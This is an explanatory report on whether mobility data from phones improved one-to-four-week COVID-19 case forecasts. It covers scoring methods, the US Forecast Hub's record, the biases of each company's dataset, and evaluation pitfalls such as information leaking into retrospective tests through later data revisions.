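# Mobility data in COVID-19 case forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and the bias it can introduce

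## How case forecasts are made and scored, and what mobility data records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, universities, companies and government agencies published forecasts of how many new cases health departments would report over the next one to four weeks. Routine surveillance offered few signs of spread earlier than case counts, so some forecasters tried data that might change sooner, such as mobility data, which are records of where people went and how far, gathered mostly from their phones. Did mobility data make these forecasts more accurate than past case counts alone, and for whom, given that phone records capture some people's movement far better than others'?

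### What a case forecast predicts

A case forecast predicts how many cases health authorities will report for one place in one period, usually a county, a state or a country in one week. Reported cases differ from infections because people who never take a test are not counted, and those who do are counted only after a delay. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Performance Improvements and Bias*, warn that counts from the early pandemic may reflect the true spread poorly, largely because tests were scarce. A forecast can therefore match the reported number exactly and still misjudge how many people are catching the virus.

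The main public archive of such forecasts in the United States is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in April 2020 with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules. Any team could submit forecasts in the Hub's format, using whatever data it liked. Case forecasts began in July 2020. Each one predicts the number of new cases in a week from Sunday to Saturday, calculated as the difference between the cumulative totals on two successive Saturdays. The horizon is how far ahead that week is. This report covers horizons of one to four weeks, though the Hub stored case forecasts for up to eight.

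Teams could submit a range of possible case counts as seven quantiles, from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th. A quantile is a number that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. For example, a 90th-percentile forecast of 120 means that the team sees a 90% chance of 120 cases or fewer. Forecasts of deaths could have 23 quantiles. The Hub asked for fewer on cases because it accepted case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties, and cases were the only outcome it accepted at county level.

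### The same model with and without movement

An autoregressive model predicts a series from the series' own recent values. In its simplest form it fits on one line:

cases(t + h) = a + b × cases(t) + error

Here t is the week of the forecast, h is the horizon, and a and b are numbers that the forecaster estimates from earlier data. The version with movement has one more term:

cases(t + h) = a + b × cases(t) + g × mobility(t − k) + error

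The mobility signal can be any measure of human movement. The lag k cannot be negative, because future movement data is not available when the forecast is made. Suppose that h is two weeks, a is 10 and b is 1.1, and that a county reported 200 cases this week. The first model forecasts 10 + 1.1 × 200 = 230 cases. If workplace visits are 20% below their pre-pandemic level and g is 1.5 cases per percentage point, the second model subtracts 30 and forecasts 200. (In practice, fitting the extra term would also change a and b.) The first model is the case-only baseline, and the mobility term is worth including only if the second model's forecasts are consistently closer to the reported counts.

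Abrar and colleagues built pairs of this kind for individual US counties, at horizons of 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, using seven-day averages of cases between 18 March and 30 November 2020. Besides linear regressions, they fitted ARIMA models, which extend autoregression by using recent forecast errors and can model changes in the series instead of its level. In one set-up, they fitted the regressions to the first 70% of days and tested them on the rest. This is an out-of-sample test, meaning that it uses dates that played no part in the fitting. Such tests matter because adding a term to a model almost always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it.

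Their mobility term uses data from ten days before the predicted cases. If that lag held at every horizon, as they describe, a forecast 14 days ahead would need mobility data from four days after the forecast date, which a forecaster working in real time would not have.

### How to score a forecast

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reported case counts, and it is measured in cases. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so populous counties and surge weeks dominate an RMSE pooled over many places.

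Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't change when every forecast is too high or too low by the same amount or proportion. If a county reports 100, 200 and 300 cases in three successive weeks and the forecasts were 50, 100 and 150, every forecast is half the reported count and the RMSE is 108 cases, but the correlation is 1. Abrar and colleagues subtract the case-only model's correlation from the mobility model's. A positive difference means the mobility model's forecasts track the ups and downs in cases better, though they may still be far too low throughout.

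Out-of-sample R² compares the squared misses with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average outcome over the test period (some authors use the average from the fitting period instead). A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average every week, and anything below 0 is worse than that. The halved forecasts above, with their perfect correlation, get 1 − 35,000/20,000 = −0.75.

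These three scores judge a single number per week. For a quantile, a miss on one side should cost more than a miss on the other, and the usual score is the pinball loss. At quantile level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) it is:

- τ(y − f) if y is at least f
- (1 − τ)(f − y) otherwise

If 100 cases are observed, a 90th-percentile forecast of 80 has a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while a forecast of 120 has a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Both miss by 20 cases, but the low forecast has the larger loss because a 90th percentile should be at or above the outcome nine times in ten. For the median, τ is 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

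The weighted interval score (WIS) condenses a whole set of quantiles into one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to apply it to the Hub's forecasts, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on disease forecasting from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in the field. The first step is to pair the quantiles into intervals. The 25th and 75th percentiles bound a 50% interval, the 10th and 90th an 80% interval, the 2.5th and 97.5th a 95% interval. Each interval should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and with ends l and u its score is:

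IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

A wide interval costs something even when it contains the outcome. A miss costs more, and most of all for an interval that was meant to be nearly certain. With m for the median forecast and K for the number of intervals, the combined score is:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½)

Suppose a team's seven quantiles are 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 120 and 150, and the county reports 100 cases. The median is off by 20 and contributes 10. The 50% interval, from 70 to 90, is 20 wide and misses by 10, so its score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 and it contributes 15. The 80% interval contributes 6 and the 95% interval 2.5. The total of 33.5, divided by 3.5, gives a WIS of 9.6. Bracher and colleagues show that doubling the seven quantiles' pinball losses and averaging them gives the same figure. Lower scores are better. The unit is again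 cases, and a forecast of 80 alone would score its absolute error, 20.

### The Hub's record with cases

WIS tends to rise with the number of cases, so a raw average makes forecasts look worse in places with more cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, therefore compare each model with the Hub's naive baseline, which uses the latest weekly count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks and sets its uncertainty from past changes. A relative WIS below 1 means that a model did better than the baseline. Across about 9.7 million forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021, seven of 22 teams did better for states and territories, and 11 did for the nation as a whole. The 95% intervals were also far too narrow during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when they contained the reported count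 less than half the time.

The Hub's ensemble, which takes the median of all submitted forecasts at each quantile, was among the few that beat the naive baseline at every geographic scale. But pooling does not remove flaws that the models share. CDC's *Behind the Model* gives the example that if all the models use a dataset with certain populations missing, the ensemble will reflect the same bias.

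Seven of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated used mobility data. The models' ranking cannot show whether the data helped, because the models also differed in many other ways, and the teams' descriptions were too short for the evaluators to tell which features made a forecast good. Beating the naive baseline does not show it either, because the baseline is not the same model without the mobility term.

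In September 2021 the Hub cut the horizon of its main ensemble of case forecasts to one week. On 22 December 2021 the CDC stopped communicating case forecasts to the public because they had repeatedly proved unreliable during surges. Lopez and colleagues found that, for the last set of ensemble forecasts the CDC posted that month, the counts later reported fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon. The CDC (2026) archive of case and death forecasts dates the end of the case forecasts to February 2022. Teams kept submitting after that, and *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* uses county forecasts up to October 2022.

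Official US forecasts no longer target cases. The Hub, now under the CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, collects forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the following three. CDC says it uses admissions because hospitals have reported them widely, the numbers are large enough to forecast, and managers can respond to a surge by adding staff or delaying elective surgery. In June 2025 the Hub added the share of emergency-department visits due to COVID-19. According to CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts*, 12 groups contributed admissions forecasts in mid-October 2026 and three contributed forecasts of emergency visits. Forecasts of both targets are national, state and territorial, and no longer cover counties, where most work on mobility data and unequal accuracy has to be done.

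### What each mobility dataset counts

The virus spreads through contact between people. The main mobility datasets record proxies for contact rather than contact itself, mainly mobility indexes and trip flows. A mobility index is a single number for one area, such as workplace visits relative to a pre-pandemic level. A trip flow is the number of trips from one place to another in a given period.

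Abrar and colleagues tested nine series from four companies and kept only counties with figures for every day of their study period. How many of the 3,143 US counties survived that rule varied a great deal:

| Series | What it counts | Reference level, 2020 | Counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, workplaces | Users at work for more than an hour | Same weekday, 3 January to 6 February | 990 |
| Apple, driving | Requests for driving directions | 13 January | 2,064 |
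| Descartes Labs | Typical greatest distance from the day's starting point | Weekdays, 17 February to 7 March | 2,551 |
| SafeGraph, seven – less one – series of visits and flows | Visits to places; trips between counties | 17 February to 7 March | 3,065 to 3,116 |

SafeGraph's six series measure flows into and out of each county and visits to grocery stores, restaurants, schools and religious organisations. Companies use different reference levels, so a 40% fall in one company's series is not equivalent to a 40% fall in another's.

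Google's Community Mobility Reports used data from users who had turned on Location History, which is off by default. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. For shops, parks and transit stations, Google counted the users who visited each type of place in an area each day. For workplaces, it counted users who spent more than an hour at their place of work and assigned them to the area where they live. It then published the percentage change from the reference level. If 1,000 users in a county went to work on a typical January Friday and 600 did so on a Friday in April, the figure is −40%. The residential series instead measures average hours at home. People who already spend 16 hours a day at home can increase that by at most 50%, so this series varies within a narrow range.

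Google's privacy rules left some places without figures. Google added random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 users for county-level visits, and dropped any count that came out below 100. It also withheld any percentage that had a 5% or greater chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points. Noise of six users distorts a count of 150 far more than a count of 10,000, so the gaps fall where Google had few users. Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* advises against comparing rural with urban regions, and urges caution over periods longer than six months, because people move house and Google reclassifies places.

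Apple (2020) built its figures from requests for driving, walking or public transport directions in Apple Maps. Requests don't correspond exactly to trips, since commuters who know the way to work have little reason to ask for directions. The reference level is a single Monday, so the ordinary difference between weekdays and weekends stays in the series.

*Mobility Changes in Response to COVID-19* (Warren and Skillman, 2020) describes a mobility index from Descartes Labs, a company that analyses geographic data. The index uses phones with at least ten location reports spread over eight hours or more of the day. Warren and Skillman measured each phone's greatest distance from its first position and found the median for the area. They then divided the median by the reference level and multiplied by 100, so an index of 100 is normal. In New York State the median fell from 5.2 kilometres on 2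 March 2020 to 31 metres on 23 March. Once more than half the phones in an area stay at home, the median is near zero however far the others travel, including those of people still commuting to work.

The Descartes sample covered at most a few per cent of devices, and its make-up depended on which apps supplied the data. Warren and Skillman traced an apparent fall in movement in some countries in February 2020 to this dependence on apps. The series for Singapore and Malaysia were much steadier with a second source of data.

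SafeGraph's data had finer detail. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, SafeGraph (2022) wrote that it obtained anonymised data from aggregators, and that the data came from a small fraction of US devices, whose users had consented. Kang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Multiscale dynamic human mobility flow dataset in the U.S*, put the sample at about 10% of the population. A phone's home is the census block group, a small statistical area, where it is most often located at night over six weeks. A cluster of signals lasting at least a minute counts as a visit, and software matches visits to a list of more than five million places. The trip flows are counts of the phones from each home area that are detected in each destination.

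Kang and colleagues then scale these flows up to the whole population:

estimated flow = phones observed × (population of home area / phones living there)

If an area has 10,000 residents and 1,000 phones in the sample, and 40 of those phones appear in the next county, the estimate is 400 people. This assumes that residents outside the sample travel like those inside it. The researchers compared the distribution of scaled flows between counties with that of the raw flows and found a close linear match (R² = 0.958). Since they computed the scaled flows from the raw ones, the match is weak evidence about people outside the sample. They also report a high correlation with official commuting figures, which is a better test.

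Google also held a trip-flow dataset that it did not release to the public. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used it with the company's permission. This dataset too came from Location History users, with noise added and flows of fewer than 100 users removed.

Mobile operators' networks log which mast a phone connects to, without needing an app. This places the phone somewhere in the mast's service area, which spans a few streets in a city and many kilometres in open country. The records include basic phones as well as smartphones, but only those of the operator's own customers. Ticket gates and roadside sensors count passengers and vehicles without relying on phones. They register almost all the passengers and vehicles that pass, but they seldom show where the travellers live, and they omit people on foot.

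### What a forecaster can obtain in 2026

These companies no longer release new data for free. Apple's series stops on 13 April 2022, and that October Finazzi (2022) wrote in *Replacing discontinued Big Tech mobility reports* that Apple's reports were no longer available. Rearc's *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*, a listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, has a copy of the data. Google stopped on 15 October 2022 but promises on its *Community Mobility Reports* help page that everything already published will stay public. The site was still online on 17 May 2026, according to an automated check by MIDAS, a catalogue of infectious-disease data. The end date for Descartes Labs is less clear, but Abrar and colleagues reported in 2023 that none of the four companies still offered its data free.

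SafeGraph (2022) announced in September that academic access to its data would move to Dewey, a data platform that universities subscribe to. Two months later, the analytics company Advan bought the product that contained the visit counts (Advan Research, *Advan Acquires SafeGraph's Patterns Business*, 2022). *Exploring Economic Sectoral Dynamics Through High-resolution Mobility Data* (2025) describes Advan's dataset as similar to the old one, and notes that the loss of public access has limited research over longer periods. The University of Notre Dame's *Dewey Data* page lists both companies' data for its members. At the University of Michigan, the Population Studies Center's *Get Access to Dewey Data* page restricts use to academic research, so a health department would presumably have to buy the same data to use it for routine forecasting.

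Hibbert (2026), in *The pandemic is over but health threats remain*, reports that since the pandemic, the network scientist Alessandro Vespignani and his team at Northeastern University have built datasets on how Americans move and interact. A dashboard tracks population movement in real time, and a software package, Epydemix, lets health agencies compare transmission scenarios using their own data.

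## Why movement can run ahead of reported cases, and when it stops doing so

In 2020, infections typically took about ten days to appear in the case counts, while the previous day's mobility data reflected behaviour that was still causing infections. When people suddenly stop going out, mobility data can therefore change within a day while case counts keep climbing. How useful this lead is depends on how long the delays are and how closely movement follows contact.

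### From a trip to a reported case

The chain from movement to a reported case runs through contact, infection, symptoms and a test. Movement, contact and infection can happen within minutes, as when a commuter boards a bus, sits beside someone infectious and breathes in the virus. But the commuter's phone would record the same trip if the bus were empty, and it doesn't record contact between people who share a flat. Someone who caught the virus before a lockdown can still infect the rest of the household during it, so infections may fall more slowly than trips.

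Cases are reported days after infection because symptoms take time to appear, people wait before taking a test, and laboratories and health departments add delays of their own. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 147 studies, puts the average time from infection to symptoms at 6.5 days for the original virus. For Belgium, *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* gives averages of 2.3 days from first symptoms to the test and 2.9 days to the positive result. In New York City in August and September 2020, an average of 3.3 days passed between the test and the report, and only 4% of cases were reported on the day of the test, according to *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*. For Sapporo in Japan, *Patient Characteristics and Public Health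 Office Factors Associated With Long Reporting Delay* gives 3.2 days from first symptoms to the report for patients with a known link to another case, and 3.7 days for the rest.

Adding the 6.5 days before symptoms gives an average delay from infection to report of about ten days for Sapporo, and about twelve for a place with Belgium's wait for a test and New York's reporting delay. Individual delays vary widely around these averages. In Sapporo, the standard deviation of the last stage alone was more than two and a half days. Because of this variation, a sudden drop in infections appears in the reports as a gradual decline.

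The lead also shrank as the pandemic went on. Xu and colleagues put the time from infection to symptoms at 3.5 days for Omicron BA.1, an early form of the variant that spread worldwide from late 2021. Laboratories were also fast by then. From mid-November 2020, 95% of Belgian samples had a result by the next day, according to *One year of laboratory-based COVID-19 surveillance system in Belgium*. Adding Omicron's 3.5 days to the Belgian average of 2.9 days from symptoms to result gives 6.4 days from infection to result. The ten-day lag that Abrar and colleagues built into their county models was reasonable for 2020 but would have been too long for Omicron.

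### What a ten-day lead is worth

Suppose that each infection causes 1.3 others, that a generation (the time from one infection to the next) lasts five days, and that cases are reported ten days after infection. Xu and colleagues found an average of 4.8 days between the start of symptoms in one patient and in the person they infected. Today people cut their movement sharply, and from now on each infection causes only 0.8 others.

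Infections start to fall at once, but reported cases go on growing for ten days because the infections behind them have already happened. They reach 1.3² = 1.69 times today's count, and only then do they shrink. For a horizon of h days, the two paths are:

- case-only projection: 1.3^(h/5)
- true path after day 10: 1.69 × 0.8^((h − 10)/5)

The table gives both as multiples of today's reported cases. Its last two columns change one assumption each.

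| Days ahead | Case-only projection | True path | If movement recovers after a week | If each infection still causes 1.1 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 28 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

At seven days, the case-only projection is exactly right, so mobility data could not improve it. At 14 days, it is almost 50% too high. By 28 days, it is nearly six times too high, and a forecaster who knew about the drop in movement and its effect would avoid the whole error.

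That large gain at 28 days is also the least reliable. Cases reported on day 28 come from infections on day 18, so the forecast depends on more than two weeks of future movement. If people return to their earlier level of movement after a week, the true figure is 2.2, not the 0.8 forecast from movement data. If they return after three days, it is 3.2, which is closer to the case-only projection of 4.3.

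The forecaster must also know how much a given drop in movement reduces transmission. If each infection still causes 1.1 others but the forecast assumed 0.8, the forecast is too low by about a fifth at 14 days and about two thirds at 28 days, because the error compounds with each generation of infections. On these numbers, two weeks looks like the most promising horizon because it is long enough for movement's lead over reported cases to matter, and the forecast depends on only four days of movement that have not yet been observed.

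Mobility data improve a case forecast only when movement changes. In weeks when movement and everything else stay the same, the case-only projection is right at every horizon, and a mobility term can only add noise.

### Evidence from the first wave

*Monitoring the COVID-19 epidemic with nationwide telecommunication data* (Persson, Parie and Feuerriegel, 2021) analysed about 1.5 billion trips made in Switzerland between 10 February and 26 April 2020. The mobile operator Swisscom counted a trip whenever a SIM card moved to another postcode area after 20 minutes in one place, and had each day's records ready the next day. In the first week with all the main restrictions in force, the Swiss made 49% fewer trips than in the same week of 2019.

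The researchers related each canton's reported cases to its trips 7 to 13 days earlier. They adjusted for population, the day of the week, lasting differences between cantons and the time since each canton's first case. A 1% fall in trips predicted 0.88% fewer reported cases seven days later (95% credible interval 0.7 to 1.1) and 1.11% fewer 13 days later (0.9 to 1.6). Changes in commuting predicted smaller changes in cases than changes in other trips did.

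Persson and colleagues call these estimates conditional associations, because the restrictions reduced both trips and cases. They also tried to estimate how much of the restrictions' effect on cases came from fewer trips. Closing shops, restaurants and bars reduced reported cases, but at several lags the fall in trips accounted for only about a third of that reduction. The rest came from other changes in behaviour, which the phone records did not capture. Their main regression does not include recent case counts, so it cannot show what trip data would add to a forecast that already uses those counts.

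The best-known American study covers the 25 counties with the most confirmed cases on 16 April 2020, leaving out King County in Washington State, where the outbreak began earlier. Badr, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA*, divided each day's trips into, out of and within a county by the normal number for that weekday in January. By 17 April this mobility ratio had dropped to 0.35 in New York City and 0.63 in Harris County, Texas. They compared it with a growth ratio:

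growth ratio = log(average daily cases over the last 3 days) / log(average daily cases over the last 7 days)

A county that averaged 100 cases a day over the past week and 80 over the past three days scores log 80 / log 100 = 0.95. Anything below 1 means growth is slowing or cases are falling. The measure depends partly on the size of the outbreak, since a county with a tenth as many cases would score 0.90 for the same percentage decline.

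The two ratios matched best when Badr and colleagues shifted mobility by 11 days, though shifts of 9 to 12 days worked almost as well. An 11-day shift agrees well with the delays above. At 11 days, the correlation was above 0.7 in 20 of the 25 counties and ranged from 0.53 in Harris County to 0.90 in Essex County, New Jersey.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In most of the counties, trips fell steeply in the second half of March and then levelled off, and case growth slowed some time later. Two series that each have one large fall will correlate strongly at any lag that roughly lines up the falls. The correlation stayed above 0.7 at lags of up to 20 days, so the delay could not be estimated very precisely from these data. Badr and colleagues also had to assume that people who make fewer trips have less physical contact, which was probably true in March 2020.

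Case counts in those weeks also depended heavily on who could get a test. For France and Italy, Iacus, Santamaria and colleagues (2020), in *Human mobility and COVID-19 initial dynamics*, instead used excess deaths (deaths above the previous year's level). In Haut-Rhin, the French department with one of the country's first large outbreaks, the curve of cumulative excess deaths followed the curve of reduced movement by 14 days, and in Italian provinces the lag was 14 to 20 days. The fit in Haut-Rhin was almost perfect (R² = 0.98), but cumulative deaths can only rise, and the reduction in movement also rose and then stayed high, so the two curves could match closely even if they were unrelated. The French lag also seems too short, because Iacus and colleagues cite about five days from infection to symptoms and a median of 14 from symptoms to death, or about 19 days in total.

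### Why the link weakened

Gatalo, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between phone mobility data and COVID-19 cases*, repeated the American analysis with three measures from the data company Unacast: distance travelled, visits to non-essential places, and the density of encounters between phones. From 27 March to 20 April 2020, the correlation with case growth across counties was around 0.6. When they extended the analysis to 22 July, as people began to move about more, the correlation dropped to 0.11 or less for all three measures, including encounter density, the measure closest to contact.

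Badr and Gardner, two members of the team behind the 25-county study, found the same when they extended their work to every affected US county from 16 March to 16 September. Their letter, which Technology Times (2020) reprinted from The Lancet, reports that the strong link disappeared after April. It remained absent when they grouped counties by outbreak size or by whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. Within March and April, the link was strongest in counties with large outbreaks and slowing growth, and the original 25 largely fit that description. Researchers at Apple later analysed a year of data from 94% of US counties and found that even the early association was not robust outside large metropolitan areas.

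A simple product helps to explain what happened. The average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect is:

close contacts while infectious × chance of infection per contact × share of contacts who are not immune

Movement affects only the number of contacts. Suppose that at normal movement an infected person has 13 close contacts, each with a 10% chance of infection, and nobody is immune. That person infects 1.3 others on average, and cases grow. If masks halve the chance of infection, the average drops to 0.65 and cases fall. A more contagious variant with a 15% chance raises the original 1.3 to 1.95, while immunity in 40% of the population lowers it to 0.78. The mobility index is the same in all these situations, so a model fitted to the relationship between movement and growth in March 2020 would get most of them wrong.

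The first factor also became less closely tied to movement. Shoppers who keep two metres apart make the same trip with fewer close contacts. Gatalo and colleagues add that a small number of people probably cause a large share of infections, often at gatherings. A crowded party may lead to dozens of infections but adds only a few trips to the thousands a county records that day.

Changes in testing alter the relationship between infections and reported cases. If a health department starts to find 30% of infections instead of 15%, reported cases double even though neither movement nor the epidemic has changed. People also tend to stay at home more when they hear that cases are rising, so falling movement accompanies rising cases. Forecasters hope to use the opposite pattern, in which more movement is followed by more cases. Over a long period the two patterns partly cancel out.

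Badr and Gardner think the spring correlation probably never reflected movement alone. Americans took up distancing, handwashing and other precautions in the same few weeks as they stopped travelling, so the fall in trips was a proxy for all of these changes. After the shutdowns, people resumed some activities and kept some precautions, in combinations that differed from place to place. Badr and Gardner warn that models that rely on mobility data alone to set transmission are likely to forecast badly.

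Movement looks more useful when a model accounts for immunity and variants separately. In *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Trauer, Shipman and colleagues (2026) built such a model for 122 countries, for most of them covering the period before 5% of the population had been vaccinated. The model includes a correction, which can change every week, for whatever its other parts fail to explain. If movement matters, adding mobility data should make the corrections smaller. They were clearly smaller in most of Western Europe and North America, but in 47 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and several in Africa, the version without mobility data needed the smallest corrections.

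This may be partly because people in poorer countries could not give up the contacts that mattered most, such as informal work and caring for relatives. Changes in who used smartphones may also have distorted the data. In the richer countries, visits to shops and transit stations often tracked transmission, while visits to parks seldom did. Phone data include both as movement, but the virus spreads far more easily indoors.

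Trauer and colleagues also estimated how strongly transmission responds to movement, by raising the mobility index to a power. In most of the richer countries the power was between 0.8 and 2. It could reach 2 because a general drop in movement keeps both the infectious person and the people they might infect at home. In the worked example, a 38% fall in movement cuts the reproduction number from 1.3 to 0.8 if the power is 1, and to about 0.5 if it is 2. The researchers could estimate the power for each country because they had data for the whole period, which a forecaster at the time did not have.

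### Does movement add anything to past cases?

Movement can correlate strongly with later cases even when it adds no new information to a forecast. If cases have been falling for two weeks, a forecaster could predict a further fall from the case counts alone, whatever happened to movement beforehand. A more relevant test is whether past movement reduces the uncertainty that remains once past cases are known.

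Transfer entropy measures exactly this. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, and for a lag of l weeks:

transfer entropy = uncertainty about cases now, given cases l weeks ago − uncertainty about cases now, given both cases and movement l weeks ago

Suppose past cases leave an even chance that cases will rise or fall this week, which is one bit of uncertainty. If past movement shifts the odds to 80:20, 0.72 bits remain, and the transfer entropy is the 0.28 bits removed. It would be zero if movement left the odds at 50:50. Unlike correlation, transfer entropy does not assume a straight-line relationship.

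Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2023), in *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, calculated it for 233 provinces of Austria, France, Italy and Spain between September 2020 and July 2021. Short series can produce positive values by chance, so they subtracted the value they got from shuffled data. Their main signals came from Facebook users who shared their location. Two of these signals count movement, one within map squares about 600 metres wide and the other between squares in the same province. A third, the contact rate, is based on the probability that two users are in the same place at the same time.

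The table gives the percentage of provinces in which each signal carried statistically significant information about later cases, beyond what past cases already held.

| Lag | Contact rate | Movement between squares | Movement within a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 19% | 3% |
| 3 weeks | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 weeks | 27% | 22% | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 35% | 27% | 10% |

At a lag of two weeks, when the chain of delays makes movement most likely to predict cases, each signal was informative in fewer than a fifth of provinces. With the threshold that Delussu and colleagues used, about 1% would pass by chance, so the 3% for movement within a square is negligible. Where a signal did pass, it removed 4 to 6% of the uncertainty on average. They also ran the test on a relationship known to exist, between reported cases and deaths two weeks later. It was significant in 79% of provinces, where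 it removed 11% of the uncertainty on average, so the method can detect a real lead in series of this length.

Contact rates predicted cases better than movement did at four weeks ahead and beyond, as one would expect if trips are only a proxy for contact. They were most informative at about six weeks, which is several times the delay between an infection and its report. Some slower process must therefore be involved, perhaps the build-up of infections over several generations of transmission or the timetable of restrictions.

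Movement carried more information about cases between September 2020 and January 2021, when all four countries restricted movement and few people were vaccinated, than over the full period. Results were also better for larger areas, because their counts are less noisy. Movement between squares was significant in all 12 French regions, the larger units that contain the provinces. Movement within a square was less informative about later deaths in provinces where many people commute across the boundary. Commuting affected the contact rate less, provided the sample of users stayed consistent over time.

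Even a significant result does not guarantee a better forecast. Delussu and colleagues used the whole series to estimate the relationship between movement and cases in each province. A forecaster in November 2020 would have had only about ten weeks of that series, and would have had to apply the estimated relationship to later weeks, when masks, variants and testing could change it. Out-of-sample tests against a case-only baseline are needed to show whether movement data improved forecasts under those conditions.

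## What counts as an improvement over forecasting from recent cases alone

Added value is the reduction in out-of-sample error when a forecaster adds a mobility signal to a case-only baseline. As a percentage, it is:

added value = 100 × (error without mobility − error with mobility) / error without mobility

If adding mobility data lowers the average WIS from 20 cases to 18, the added value is 10%. If it raises the average to 21, the added value is −5%, and the forecasts were better without mobility data. The figure means little unless the two versions are the same model with and without mobility data, the test dates are new to both, neither uses information from after the forecast date, and the case-only version makes good use of recent cases. A study that breaks any of these conditions can report a gain that health departments would not have seen in practice.

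### The same model, tested on new dates

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) carefully tested whether adding another signal improves on forecasts from cases alone. Three of their five signals came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey about illness in the community, and one from Google searches for loss of smell or taste. None measured mobility, but the design would work just as well for it. Their case-only baseline is an autoregressive model that predicts case rates 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The other version adds the signal's values on the same three dates. For each day from June to December 2020, they fitted both versions to the latest 21 days of data from 306 hospital regions and forecast from there.

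Since the versions differ only in the signal, any difference in WIS must come from adding it. Adding even an irrelevant variable can sometimes make a model's forecasts more stable, so McDonald and colleagues repeated the comparison with random noise in place of each signal. The noise brought essentially no improvement. *Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data* (2024) makes the same with-and-without comparison for ten mobility datasets in US counties.

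The models with and without mobility data also have to cover the same places. Suppose a case-only model misses by 20% on average in large counties and 40% in small ones, and half the counties are small. Its overall error is 30%. A mobility model that runs only in the large counties, where phone data is plentiful, could also miss by 20% and appear to cut the error by a third, even though the phone data did not improve the forecasts.

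Out-of-sample scores can overstate a model's accuracy when the test days are scattered among the training days. Many studies average cases over seven days, so Tuesday's figure shares six days with Monday's. If researchers fit a model to Monday and Wednesday and test it on Tuesday, the training data almost contains the answer. A slowly changing mobility index then gives a flexible model another way to identify the week and reproduce the counts from neighbouring days, which makes the index appear to improve the forecast. Holding out blocks of consecutive weeks reduces this problem, and fitting only to dates before the forecast, as McDonald and colleagues did, removes it.

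Trying many signals and keeping the best one has a similar effect. If 20 worthless signals, independent of one another, each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Data as they stood on the forecast date

Health departments often correct case counts after publishing them. Lopez and colleagues compared the first published figures for US states with those on file in April 2022 and found revisions in 17% of weeks, affecting 43 of 51 jurisdictions. In the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a correction on 19 October 2020 lowered a spike in the published case rates and also changed earlier figures. A researcher who repeats the forecast with today's data uses the corrected figures, but a forecaster working the day before the correction had to extrapolate from the spike.

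Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, show how large the advantage can be. They re-examined a Google system that appeared to beat the CDC's ensemble by 11% on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season, with an average WIS of 25.9 against 29.1. The ensemble's forecasts dated from the time, while Google's retrospective ones used the corrected data. Where later revisions had changed the latest figure by more than a quarter, Google's WIS was 31% lower than the ensemble's. Where they had changed it by 1% or less, the two were level. Just nine of the 1,430 forecasts compared accounted for a fifth of the whole gain. (A revised version of the system later competed in real time and topped the rankings for three diseases, so the method itself may well be good.)

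A with-and-without comparison is less exposed to this problem because both versions use the same case file, but it can still be affected. When McDonald and colleagues repeated their experiments with final data, they got scores up to 10% better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. The ranking of the signals also changed. Two signals based on insurance claims performed almost equally on final data, but one was clearly better on the data available at the time because its early figures needed less correction.

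Testing forecasts on revised data could understate or overstate the value of mobility data. Companies usually published movement figures within days, while the latest case counts were often provisional, so mobility data might have improved forecasts more in real time than a test on corrected counts suggests. But if a company later filled gaps or reclassified places, researchers would be testing with cleaner data than forecasters had, which could exaggerate the benefit.

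### Movement that had not happened yet

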